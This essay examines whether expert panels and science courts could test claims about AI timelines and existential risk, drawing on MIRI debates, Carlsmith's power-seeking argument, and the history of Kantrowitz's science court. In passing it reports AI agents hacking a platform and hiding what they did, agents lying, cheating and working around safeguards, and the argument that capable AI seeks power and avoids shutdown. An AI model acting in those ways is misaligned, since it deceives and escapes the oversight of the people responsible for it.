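# Expert panels as a test of claims about AI timelines and AI risk

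## What a panel would be asked to judge

An expert panel is a small group of people with relevant knowledge who examine a stated question and publish a joint finding. Some people who work on AI risk have proposed using panels to check claims about when very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Donors, officials and voters have to decide whether to act on these claims, but few of them could work through the technical arguments alone.

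In 2013 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, turned the idea into a practical problem. Suppose, wrote the commenter, who used the name Shmi, that a rich sponsor wanted to give a lot of money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but only after an independent group of outside experts had evaluated some of its core claims. One claim was that artificial general intelligence is an existential risk within the next hundred years. Another was that MIRI had at least a few percent chance of mitigating the risk. Whom should the sponsor engage? The exchange took place in the thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*

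MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky had realised by 2003 that giving such a system human values would be a problem in itself, and the institute turned to solving it. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next several years on the mathematics of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Around 2020 its leaders grew pessimistic that the research would succeed in time, and since 2023 they have put much of their effort into warning the public.

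The stakes of Shmi's question are higher now than when it was asked. In *The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's current case, the institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares, MIRI's president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity does not have another decade.

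A panel would have to define the terms of the sponsor's first claim before judging it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. MIRI uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of human extinction or similarly bad outcomes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which billions of people could survive.

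The claim about MIRI's own chances concerns an organisation more than a technology. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out in reply that it holds only if AI is a threat, MIRI solves the problem, and nobody else would have solved it anyway. Scientists could say something useful about the threat but very little about what everyone else would have done. According to a reply to *Let's conduct a survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the large funder Open Philanthropy later decided to evaluate MIRI's technical agenda. That is a narrower question than whether AGI threatens humanity, which is what most people want a panel to judge.

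### One risk argument, taken apart

A risk argument is a chain of claims concluding that a technology may cause grave harm. Carlsmith's is easy to examine because he wrote it as six numbered premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. It concerns what he calls APS systems, which would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate understanding of the consequences of gaining power over people.

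Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, later asked superforecasters to judge the same premises. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compared their median answers with his own.

Some of the premises mix claims that call for different judges, so the premises are not quite the right units for a panel. The argument contains five kinds of claim: what physics allows, whether an engineering path exists, how fast progress will be, how the resulting system will behave, and what losses matter. The table shows where each kind appears.

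| Premise (by 2070) | Kind of claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | Engineering path, joined to speed | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Behaviour of people and firms | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Engineering path, joined to system behaviour | 40% | 58% |
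| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | System behaviour | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | Behaviour of systems and of people | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | What losses matter | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's six figures multiply to about 5%, his overall estimate in 2021; a year later he had raised it above 10%. The superforecasters' overall answer was 1%. Those totals hide where the two sides part. Over the first three premises the superforecasters were the more worried: their figures multiply to about 42%, against 21% for Carlsmith. The gap opens afterwards. Given the first three premises, Carlsmith's numbers imply a 25% chance of catastrophe and theirs about half of one percent. A panel that returned one number for the whole argument would throw this information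 away. (Multiplying all six superforecaster medians gives about 0.2%, not 1%. Medians need not multiply neatly, and people's judgments of the steps often fail to match their judgment of the whole.)

Carlsmith draws on physics in the background he gives before the first premise. Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, and signals travel along them at hundreds of metres a second. A modern computer's clock can run about ten million times faster than a neuron fires, and light carries signals about a million times faster than a nerve does. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit in a skull. Of the five kinds, this is the easiest for experts to judge, since anyone with the training can check the figures. But the figures don't show that anyone knows how to turn raw speed into thought.

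Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the fireball might start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere. Their analysis found a satisfactory margin of safety. This is the model case of a physics question that experts could settle. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of alarm about AI, attributes the physicists' confidence to laws that were straightforward and fairly well understood. Nobody has equally reliable equations for how a mind becomes more capable.

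Physical law permits plenty of machines that nobody can make, so a claim that an engineering path exists needs separate evidence, such as prototypes, costs and known obstacles. Carlsmith's first premise, without its date, is a claim of this kind. So, in large part, is his third, which compares the difficulty of two building projects. Engineers can judge such claims reasonably well when they have a specific method to assess. For example, MIRI argues that modern AI development has no way to put particular inner properties, such as goals, into a system or to verify that they are there, and machine-learning researchers can examine that argument. Whether some method not yet invented could do this is a much less well-defined question, and the words "much harder" in the third premise depend on the answer.

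The first premise also includes a date, 2070, so a reader who gives it a low probability could think APS systems are impossible or could think they are nearly certain by 2100. Carlsmith chose 2070 as a reminder that many readers, or their children, should live to see the claims confirmed or falsified, and he notes that the main arguments do not depend on the period chosen. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts his argument with timelines as a separate precondition, which is cleaner.

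In a March 2016 comment on Econlib, an economics website, Yudkowsky called timelines the hardest part of AGI to forecast and said that neither he nor anyone else had good knowledge of them. His example was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, by Yudkowsky's account, said net energy from nuclear power was fifty years away, two years before he oversaw the first reactor to go critical. Experts on a timeline panel would also have to agree on which event they were forecasting. The superforecasters gave APS systems by 2070 an 80% chance, but AGI by 2070 only 40%. The two thresholds differ, but Carlsmith leaves open whether they differ enough to explain the gap.

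The speed of AI progress matters after AGI as well as before it. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which summarizes the institute's views in the year of Shmi's question, includes the thesis of an intelligence explosion. According to this thesis, a sufficiently smart AI could improve its own methods or acquire more computers, and would reach very high levels of intelligence before it ran out of quick gains. An expert could accept an early date for AGI but reject this thesis entirely.

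The fourth premise rests mostly on claims about how a system will behave. The reasoning is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable planner has a reason to seek power whatever its final goal. This reasoning is hard to test. MIRI holds that a test in a toy setting, where a superintelligent system has no real chance to take over, cannot show what the system would do if it had one. If that is right, reassuring laboratory results are weak evidence. A sceptic may fairly answer that a claim so hard to refute in advance deserves less confidence.

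Some evidence has nonetheless begun to emerge. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Gioino reported that Soares told his interviewer the episode had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument. A panel in 2013 would have had nothing similar to examine, but a panel today would still have to extrapolate from such conduct to that of a superintelligence. The second and fifth premises also involve predicting what firms will pay for and whether governments will react to early damage, and computer scientists have no special expertise in either.

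The question of which losses matter is the least open to expert judgment. Carlsmith regards his sixth premise as substantially a matter of philosophy or ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. No measurement could show whether his figure or theirs is right. In 2013 MIRI presented its five theses as answers to "purely factual questions about AI", but two of them also make moral claims. One is that what people should do is a computationally complex object. Another is that a future lacking a single dimension of human value, such as our dislike of boredom, might lose nearly all its worth. Both are partly factual, but panelists could endorse either in full only by relying on their own moral views. A panel would do better to estimate the chance that people permanently lose control, and let the sponsor decide how bad that would be.

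### Four ways to consult experts

What the sponsor learns depends on how it consults the experts. A survey asks many people the same questions separately. It shows how divided a field is, but it usually collects few of the reasons behind the answers, and the people who reply may differ from those who do not. Around the time of Shmi's question, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, surveyed the 100 most cited authors in AI. Shulman wrote in the LessWrong thread that about a third responded.

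An assessment committee has fewer people and more time. Its members read the evidence, question one another and sign a report that gives their reasons. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed molecular manufacturing this way. Molecular manufacturing is the proposal to build large products with machines that position molecules with atomic precision. A joint report records what all the members could accept, but it may show little about how much they disagreed at the start.

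An adversarial hearing resembles a trial. The best-known design is the science court, a proposed public hearing in which advocates argue disputed facts before scientists from adjacent fields. The court would rule on particular statements and produce a public record of what each side had to concede.

In scored forecasting, forecasters assign probabilities to events that will or will not happen by a set date, and someone scores the forecasts afterwards. This produces a probability for each event and, after enough questions, a measure of calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. The method is harder to apply to long-range questions. Nobody can confirm before 2070 that the catastrophe Carlsmith describes failed to happen, and no event will ever show whether his sixth premise is true. Surveys and committees can also produce probabilities through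 expert elicitation, a formal procedure for drawing them from experts and combining them, but scoring is not part of that procedure and has to be added.

The hundred-year claim, as Shmi worded it, suits none of the four because it combines a date, a prediction about behaviour and a judgment of loss in one sentence. If the claim were split up, forecasters could assess the date and a committee could assess the engineering.

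### Where the positions divide

Disagreement about panels comes down to four questions. One is whether competent and neutral judges exist, since people who have already spent hundreds of hours on the arguments have usually taken a side. Yudkowsky replied to Shmi that he did not know whom to suggest. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, thought the main difficulty was getting first-rate people to spend that much time on the arguments.

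People also disagree about whether a panel can judge feasibility separately from timing. A finding that something is possible under known physical law is easier to defend if the panel doesn't have to give a date. But without a date, the finding may be of little use to a sponsor who has to decide this year.

The third question is how often past panels were right about new technologies. The answer affects how much weight a panel's verdict on AI deserves, and a few famous blunders or successes are not enough to settle it.

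The last question is whether argument narrows disagreement. Panels appeal to people largely because they hope that informed members who share evidence and talk at length will move closer to agreement. Carlsmith engaged with the superforecasters' written reviews, but their arguments did not change his mind much. If that is typical, a panel will publish the opinions its members started with, which means two opinions if it draws from both camps.

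## The case for convening independent scientists

The worry that a panel will merely publish its members' prior opinions is much older than the debate about AI. In the 1960s the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz complained that members of scientific advisory committees often arrived with preconceived ideas and that the public had no way to hold them to account. In 1967, as Jurs recounts in *Science Court* (2010), he proposed what he called an institution for scientific judgment.

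Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", which combine new science with politics and morals, and which somebody has to make before scientists agree. A sponsor deciding whether to fund work on AI risk faces one. Under his plan, a panel would judge the scientific questions separately from the moral and political ones. Many critics say this separation is impossible. Nobody would be both advocate and judge, and the panel would publish its findings so that others could use and criticise them. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a group of distinguished people devoted to judging.

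Kantrowitz also wanted a new rule that scientists who tell the public or officials the facts on a policy matter should be ready to answer questions in public, including from expert opponents. *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes this rule. It also quotes the backers' reason for keeping policy out of the proceedings, for which they cited Pascal's definition of tyranny as the extension of authority beyond competence. For example, a physicist may know better than anyone what a reactor can do but still have no special right to decide whether to build it.

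Allan Mazur, a sociologist at Syracuse University, independently arrived at nearly the same plan after comparing the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridation. The experts didn't address each other's arguments, and some of their rhetoric hid what they disagreed about. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) recalls newspaper advertisements that listed hundreds of scientists against nuclear power one day and hundreds in favour on another. He had come to see technical experts as no more reliable than courtroom psychiatric witnesses.

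### The procedure, step by step

President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to work out the details, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. Its interim report, *Science Court Experiment*, appeared in *Science* in August 1976.

The court starts with a policy issue that the government has to decide and turns it into questions of fact. In Mazur's example of how to separate fact from policy, scientists may be well placed to say how many cancers a given dose of radiation could cause, but they have no special wisdom about how many cancers a society should accept in return for a given amount of electricity.

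Each side would then get a case manager, an expert who argues its position. The court would invite applications from interested groups and choose among them much as an agency chooses a contractor. The design makes use of the case managers' partisanship. Mazur thought polarisation might even help, because two extreme positions are easy to tell apart.

The judges are established experts from fields near the one in dispute. They should be able to follow the evidence but have no stake in the outcome, so the task force ruled out researchers working on the disputed question and anyone else with a clear bias. For a claim about AI, the judges might be statisticians, neuroscientists or control engineers. A separate referee keeps order. The task force suggested that the referee be a scientist advised by a lawyer, so that scientists would stay responsible for the whole procedure.

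Before any hearing, the case managers write down their factual claims, and the judges check that the claims contain no value preferences. Each manager then accepts or challenges every statement on the other's list. The statements that both sides accept are already a useful result. Mazur considered this the task force's most important addition to the earlier proposals. For AI risk, a sponsor would learn which of MIRI's claims its strongest critics did not dispute.

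The challenged statements go to a public hearing, where the case managers present their evidence and cross-examine each other. The judges then publish a report that lists the accepted statements, gives their opinion on each challenged one, and identifies where nobody knows enough to reach a finding. They may suggest research that would settle an open point, but they do not recommend a policy. The task force said it had "no illusions" that the procedure would arrive at the truth, and hoped only to give urgent decisions a credible technical basis.

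### Why nobody held one

For a few months the plan looked likely to succeed. In September 1976 about 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters met in Leesburg, Virginia, to discuss it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead came as its most famous critic but endorsed a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed a trial, and both candidates in the 1976 presidential election had approved of the general principle.

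Then Jimmy Carter replaced Ford. Mazur remembers the new White House as busy with other things rather than hostile. Kantrowitz was harsher, finding that politicians would promise a science court during a campaign but, once in office, had no interest in an institution that would limit their freedom to state the scientific facts as they wanted.

Mazur also blames the name "science court", which the journalist Daniel Greenberg introduced in a snide article in February 1976. *The New York Times* soon illustrated the term with laboratory instruments in judges' robes, and critics began to write of a supreme court of science. The name brought to mind the trial of Galileo, in which an established authority decided what was true about the sun, the opposite of what the proposers intended.

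A science court came closest to being tried in Minnesota, where Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one in 1977 to deal with a bitter dispute over a high-voltage power line across the west of the state. A mediator opened talks between the utilities and the line's opponents, but the two sides never agreed to a hearing, and by the spring of 1978 the attempt had failed. Many observers took this as proof that the idea could not work. Kantrowitz objected that the idea had not been tested, because no court had sat. He also pointed to two successes. He said the threat of a science court had got both sides talking in the argument over routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that professional societies had changed their advice as a result. He also said a federal energy agency had used the procedure to evaluate designs for fusion reactors. Both accounts are weak evidence because they come from the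 idea's chief promoter.

Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, drew a narrower lesson from Minnesota. Banks thought a science court could be useful only for narrow regulatory questions, and only while the controversy remained among scientists. Once the public had joined in, it could no longer resolve the conflict effectively. This is a lot to conclude from a literature review and one failed attempt, but Mazur's experience suggests why it might be true. Whenever someone proposed such a hearing, the side that was losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the side that was winning had to be pushed because it thought it had something to lose and nothing to gain.

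If the pattern holds for AI, the people who want to stop its development would volunteer for a hearing, and the companies developing it would be reluctant. Shmi's imaginary sponsor is in a better position than Governor Perpich was, because a donor can make a hearing the condition of a gift, which would give MIRI a reason to take part. The donor would still have to find, and probably pay, someone able to argue the other side.

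### Fact forums and university trials

The idea of a science court did better outside government. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler used "fact forum" for any orderly procedure in which advocates dispute factual claims before a technically competent panel, and kept "science court" for a fact forum run by a government. A university or private group could hold a fact forum without waiting for a president's support. Drexler also put more weight on negotiation. The two sides would look for statements they could both accept, and the panel would write opinions on the claims still in dispute.

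Drexler proposed fact forums because he expected molecular machines and advanced AI to bring dangers that societies would have little time to understand. He thought competition made it nearly impossible to stop these technologies, so he wanted people to get better at seeing what was coming. The Foresight Institute, which sponsors nanotechnology conferences, lists fact forums and hypertext publishing among the "social technologies" that his book says people need for this.

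Applying the procedure to future machines changes the evidence the advocates have to argue about. A panel on a leaking waste dump can ask for health records, but when nobody has built the machine in question, the panel has only calculations, partial prototypes and known physics to go on.

The best early example of such a machine was the shield against ballistic missiles that President Reagan proposed in his Strategic Defense Initiative. The Scientist's *Contemplating a Science Court* suggested that a court might judge whether a shield in space was technically feasible and how its cost compared with that of alternatives. Others would decide whether to deploy it. Kantrowitz ran hearings on the shield's feasibility at Dartmouth College. He also ran hearings on the health effects of the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State. Mazur says each worked well in a university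 setting. They were conducted like seminars rather than trials, with a few extra rules, such as a ban on discussing policy.

Mazur tried the written stage himself at Syracuse. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino had warned that the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage lines might be dangerous. They and their scientific opponents had testified at the same regulatory hearings, but had had almost no direct contact in three years of controversy. Mazur asked Becker and Marino for a list of their factual claims and sent it to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised the list, and their opponents generally thought the new version stated what was in dispute much better. Mazur stopped there, satisfied that the factual issues could be isolated.

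Mazur concluded from this and the other trials that opposing experts disagree about fewer facts than they think. One side in the power-line dispute found that it had misunderstood the other's position, and some disagreements disappeared once somebody reworded a claim to be less extreme or more specific. Nobody had the data to settle the few that remained, so judges would have had to report that those questions had no answer yet. Mazur, who had helped to invent the science court, therefore decided that it didn't need judges. A referee could help the two sides write down what they agreed on and what they didn't, and the public would get most of the benefit.

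There is little evidence for this. There were only a few trials, the plan's inventors ran them, and the one at Syracuse ended before any hearing. Mazur himself wrote that nobody yet knew whether a science court would work as intended. But the most useful result, the pair of lists, is also the easiest to produce. Two researchers who disagree about AI timelines could try to write the lists in a few weeks with one patient referee.

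### The quarrel over adversaries

Jurs collects the main criticisms of Kantrowitz's plan, which concerned, among other things, the choice of judges and the use of opposing advocates. One complaint was that an advocate tries to win instead of seeking the truth, as a scientist is supposed to. The law professor Abraham Sofaer called adversarial procedure "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding truth because it puts fairness and due process ahead of validity. Others feared that a ruling would look more certain than it was and discourage further research, or that scientists with minority views would lose their funding.

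Another worry was that the process would be slow and expensive. Field recalls a notorious federal hearing, run on similar lines, about whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript. Field, who is sympathetic to the science court, also doubts that cross-examination adds much here. Seeing a witness under pressure may help a jury decide who is lying, but it hardly helps anyone choose between two statements of scientific fact.

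Defenders reasonably replied that experts on a disputed policy question are often advocates already, and that unless there is a hearing, they can make their case to newspapers and officials without ever having to answer each other. Preparing for a confrontation can also make people more reasonable. Field observes that parties to a dispute often don't see the weak points in their own position until they have fully prepared to defend it. This is one reason so many lawsuits settle. By one estimate, only about 5% of cases in Ontario go to trial. Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, compared how science and the law look for truth, and defended Kantrowitz's model while suggesting refinements.

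Removing the judges, as Mazur proposed, would answer the charge of authoritarianism, because nobody would issue a ruling. But it would bring back the problem that made the Minnesota attempt fail. Field points out that people who benefit from the status quo usually won't bargain until they face a possible defeat. A judge with the power to declare, for example, that the evidence is inadequate may get them to bargain. So mediation seems better when both sides are willing, and judges are worth their drawbacks when one side is not.

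Zeynep Pamuk, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has a different objection to Kantrowitz's science court. She likes its use of scientists who disagree, but not its choice of judges. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, an interview about her book *Politics and Expertise*, she calls his version "fairly elitist" because only scientists take part. She also thinks people can't debate the science separately from the policy it is meant to serve. Her court would consider a choice between two policies, such as a strict or a looser Covid-19 lockdown. Scientists on each side would present their evidence and question one another in public. A jury of randomly selected citizens would then use that evidence and their own political beliefs to choose a policy.

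Pamuk mainly criticizes advisory committees that argue in private and then present a united front. Her example is US mask advice early in the pandemic, when senior officials told the public that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. She argues that when officials reversed the advice in April 2020, many people did not trust the new guidance. She answers the objection that open disagreement would make the public stop listening to scientists altogether by arguing that it also shows people how far the disagreement extends. People who hear scientists argue about masks will notice that none of them is calling vaccines useless. She concedes that jurors would need to know more science than many citizens do now.

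Her version would help a government that needs public consent for an AI policy. It would be less useful to Shmi's sponsor, who wants to know whether a technical claim is true, because it would produce a vote on what to do about the claim. Her point about united fronts applies to both versions. If a panel on AI timelines published a single agreed date and kept its arguments private, its reputation would depend on that date, and it would have trouble explaining a later change of mind.

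### What a verdict on AI could buy

Kantrowitz and Drexler wanted better public decisions. Carl Shulman added an argument about money in the 2013 LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* He argued that if a credible panel found that MIRI had a few percent chance of preventing a catastrophe that nobody else would prevent, Shmi's rich sponsor would hardly matter, because anyone could take the finding to Bill Gates, Warren Buffett or a national government and raise billions. He noted that Buffett had already spent hundreds of millions on reducing nuclear risk, with much lower odds of averting a war.

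Elsewhere in the thread, Shulman noted that governments and donors had spent more than $100 million on the danger from asteroids, though the chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs is around one in 100 million per year. By that standard, he estimated, a 10% chance of averting an existential catastrophe would be worth trillions of dollars.

He didn't expect MIRI to get such a verdict, and wrote that no panel chosen by fair criteria would endorse those odds. But the argument doesn't depend on what the panel would find. A hearing costs very little compared with billions in funding, so an organisation that expects to persuade neutral experts has a strong reason to ask for one. If it never asks, donors may wonder why. That much money would also give everyone involved a reason to pack the panel, so the method of choosing its members would need to be public and settled in advance.

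Shulman also thought that failure to persuade experts should count against a claim, however brilliant the person making it. He would not have believed even John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, if von Neumann had made claims like MIRI's and could not give his peers compelling arguments for them. For Shulman, it would have been enough for the peers' estimates to agree within about a factor of ten.

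Expert opinion is a reasonable test of a claim only if the experts have studied the arguments for it. Most AI researchers in 2013 had never spent a week on MIRI's arguments, so their doubts gave an outsider little evidence about whether the arguments were good. A panel would pay able people to study them. If the panelists were still unconvinced after hundreds of hours, their doubts would be much stronger evidence.

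Shulman's most practical suggestion was a test that required no predictions about the distant future. A properly chosen jury of AI experts could compare research from MIRI's workshops with the work of AI researchers whose credentials were as good or better, with authorship hidden as far as possible. If the jury found MIRI's workshops many times more productive, Shulman would admit that his view of the institute was badly wrong. He doubted that Yudkowsky would predict that result.

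A sponsor could commission this comparison and have the answer within months, but it has two weaknesses. An expert might recognise MIRI's research even without a name attached, because it was so unusual. The jury would also be judging how good the research was, not whether it made anyone safer, and excellent mathematics could turn out to have no bearing on the AI systems that people eventually build. Still, the dispute was partly about whether a small team could outperform the rest of the field, and the jury's answer would be useful evidence on that question.

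Yudkowsky rejected the test, replying that evaluation by academics is a terrible way to judge anything that lacks overwhelming evidence. He said academics would reject the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology. But physicists still argue about many-worlds and nobody has revived a frozen person, so neither case yet shows that academics were wrong. Shulman answered that a National Academy of Sciences panel had examined nanotechnology and called it possible.

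## Two objections: unqualified judges and questions science cannot answer

Shulman's answer dealt with one of Yudkowsky's examples, but Yudkowsky was complaining about academic judgment in general. He also said that, until recently, academics would have rejected the claim that high-carbohydrate diets are not necessarily good for you. This example helps his case more than the others because, if he is right, academics held a wrong view and later gave it up. It also shows them correcting a mistake, but Yudkowsky did not expect them to accept work like MIRI's before the end of the world.

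Other critics of panels accept the judges but think many questions about AI risk have no scientific answer, so even ideal judges could only guess. A person can hold either objection without the other, and the two need different replies.

### Who is fit to judge

Yudkowsky explained in *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* why he found it hard to suggest judges for Shmi's sponsor. He wrote that people who spend years becoming experts on AI risk tend to be sympathetic to the claims, while most others make up an opinion on the spot and stick with it. He would have been optimistic about Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, if somebody could pay Norvig to spend a lot of time on the arguments, but he doubted that anyone could pay enough.

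Muehlhauser's longer list was Norvig, Stuart Russell, Michael Nielsen and Scott Aaronson, provided they would put in hundreds of hours. He also wanted Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, but didn't know how to get 400 hours, or ten full working weeks, of Ng's time. Muehlhauser imagined these people working through the arguments with MIRI's own staff. A sponsor who wanted a neutral verdict would have to give MIRI's critics equal time to teach the panel.

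Yudkowsky's observation may mean that the arguments are good and persuade most people who study them, or that only people who are already half persuaded study them. Russell's case shows how hard it is to tell which. He has since written about the dangers of misaligned AI, so a sceptic could now call him a partisan, while MIRI could say that he had studied the arguments. A sponsor could separate the two explanations only by choosing panelists before they had a view and recording how many changed their minds.

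A sponsor need not choose judges by academic rank. Shulman suggested instead starting with people who have high cognitive test scores, long exposure to machine learning and successful careers, then keeping those who do best on tests of judgment, such as a quiz from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours on which Yudkowsky had scored eight out of eight. Shulman predicted that this group's estimate of MIRI's chances would be much closer to his own than to Yudkowsky's.

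Yudkowsky came close to saying that outsiders can't check MIRI's claims when he wrote that he didn't see why anyone should expect to know more about the odds of solving these research problems than the participants in MIRI's workshops. Wei Dai, another commenter in the thread, replied that a typical donor has no such inside knowledge and has to go by how comparable people have fared. Dai's comparison was to philosophers who believe they have solved a philosophical problem, nearly all of whom turn out to be wrong or incomplete. If outsiders' doubts never count because they haven't studied enough, and the agreement of people who have studied always counts, no panel could produce evidence against MIRI's claims.

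Yudkowsky did not go that far, and was willing to take part in a forecasting contest if enough people agreed beforehand that a good result would change their minds. In an earlier essay, *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* (2007), he described a fair way for outsiders to criticize a claim about a machine that nobody has built. He thought the belief that a nanofactory is possible would become scientific only when somebody built one. Until then it is a best guess from known physics, and the reasoning behind it could contain a mistake. Critics can look for one, but the fact that nobody has ever seen a nanofactory is not a useful objection. Every flying machine before the Wright brothers' had crashed, yet a good theory of aerodynamics would have predicted that theirs would fly.

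This standard is also reasonable for a panel on AI. Yudkowsky's objection has some force if the panelists report only that they are unconvinced, because readers then have to trust their competence. But if the panelists identify the step in the argument that fails and explain why, anyone with the right training can check the explanation.

### What AI experts know about the arguments

Yudkowsky's remark about improvised opinions was an impression, but Severin Field (not the Field who wrote about science courts) tried to measure how well AI experts know the arguments in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry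 and 9% were AI safety researchers.

The respondents rated their knowledge of four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning or area | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
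| Instrumental convergence | Capable agents seeking similar subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
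| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |

Yudkowsky was at least partly right, because many AI experts have had little contact with the arguments about AI's risks. (In Field's abstract, 21% is the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results it is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) But knowing such terms is a rough measure of competence. More than 40% of these experts also had little or no familiarity with two established ideas in their own field. Some 77% still agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated.

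Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. More strikingly, only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", against 41% of the rest. But the first group had only about 25 people and probably included most of the safety researchers, almost all of whom rejected the statement. Most of those researchers had come through the fellowship that funded the survey.

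People who find AI risk implausible also have little reason to learn its vocabulary, so their doubt may explain their unfamiliarity with it, rather than the reverse. One part of the survey could test this. Each respondent read a randomly assigned passage and then rated the same statements again. Three passages were warnings by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per passage, so we can infer very little from this about what 400 hours would do.

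The respondents who worried most knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others. A panel of only safety researchers would have its own gap in knowledge, and a mixed panel would need time for its members to teach each other.

### Whether science is too slow

Even competent judges who had done the reading might demand more proof than anyone can produce in time. A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are good evidence. Scientists also admit only certain kinds of evidence and argument, so they reach the truth later than some far-sighted individuals. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, but scientists took about another eighty years to reach something like a consensus.

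The writer thinks there is a serious chance that such caution will get people killed in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study newer tools, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they feared having to do their normal tasks without AI, so the experiment no longer worked.

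But the writer still wants governments to keep scientific standards, and expects relaxing them to lead to vaccine bans sooner than to good rules for AI. The writer is also fairly hopeful about consensus. Researchers have now seen thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards, and they no longer have to guess whether people will connect such agents to the internet. Rapid progress makes old results obsolete, but it also produces new evidence much faster than climate scientists ever got it.

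A panel could avoid some of the delay because it can judge a claim more likely true than false and give its reasons, while journal editors have to decide whether a result is solid enough for others to build on. The sponsor would need to tell members which standard to use. Otherwise one member may reject a claim as unproven while another accepts it as probable, and they may not notice that they agree about the evidence.

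### Questions of fact beyond the reach of science

A lower standard of proof doesn't help when no practical amount of research could settle the question. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called such questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). They are questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them.

His best example is the effect of low-dose radiation on mutations in mice. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, which was close to the yearly limit for groups of people living near a nuclear plant, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to detect that increase directly with 95% confidence.

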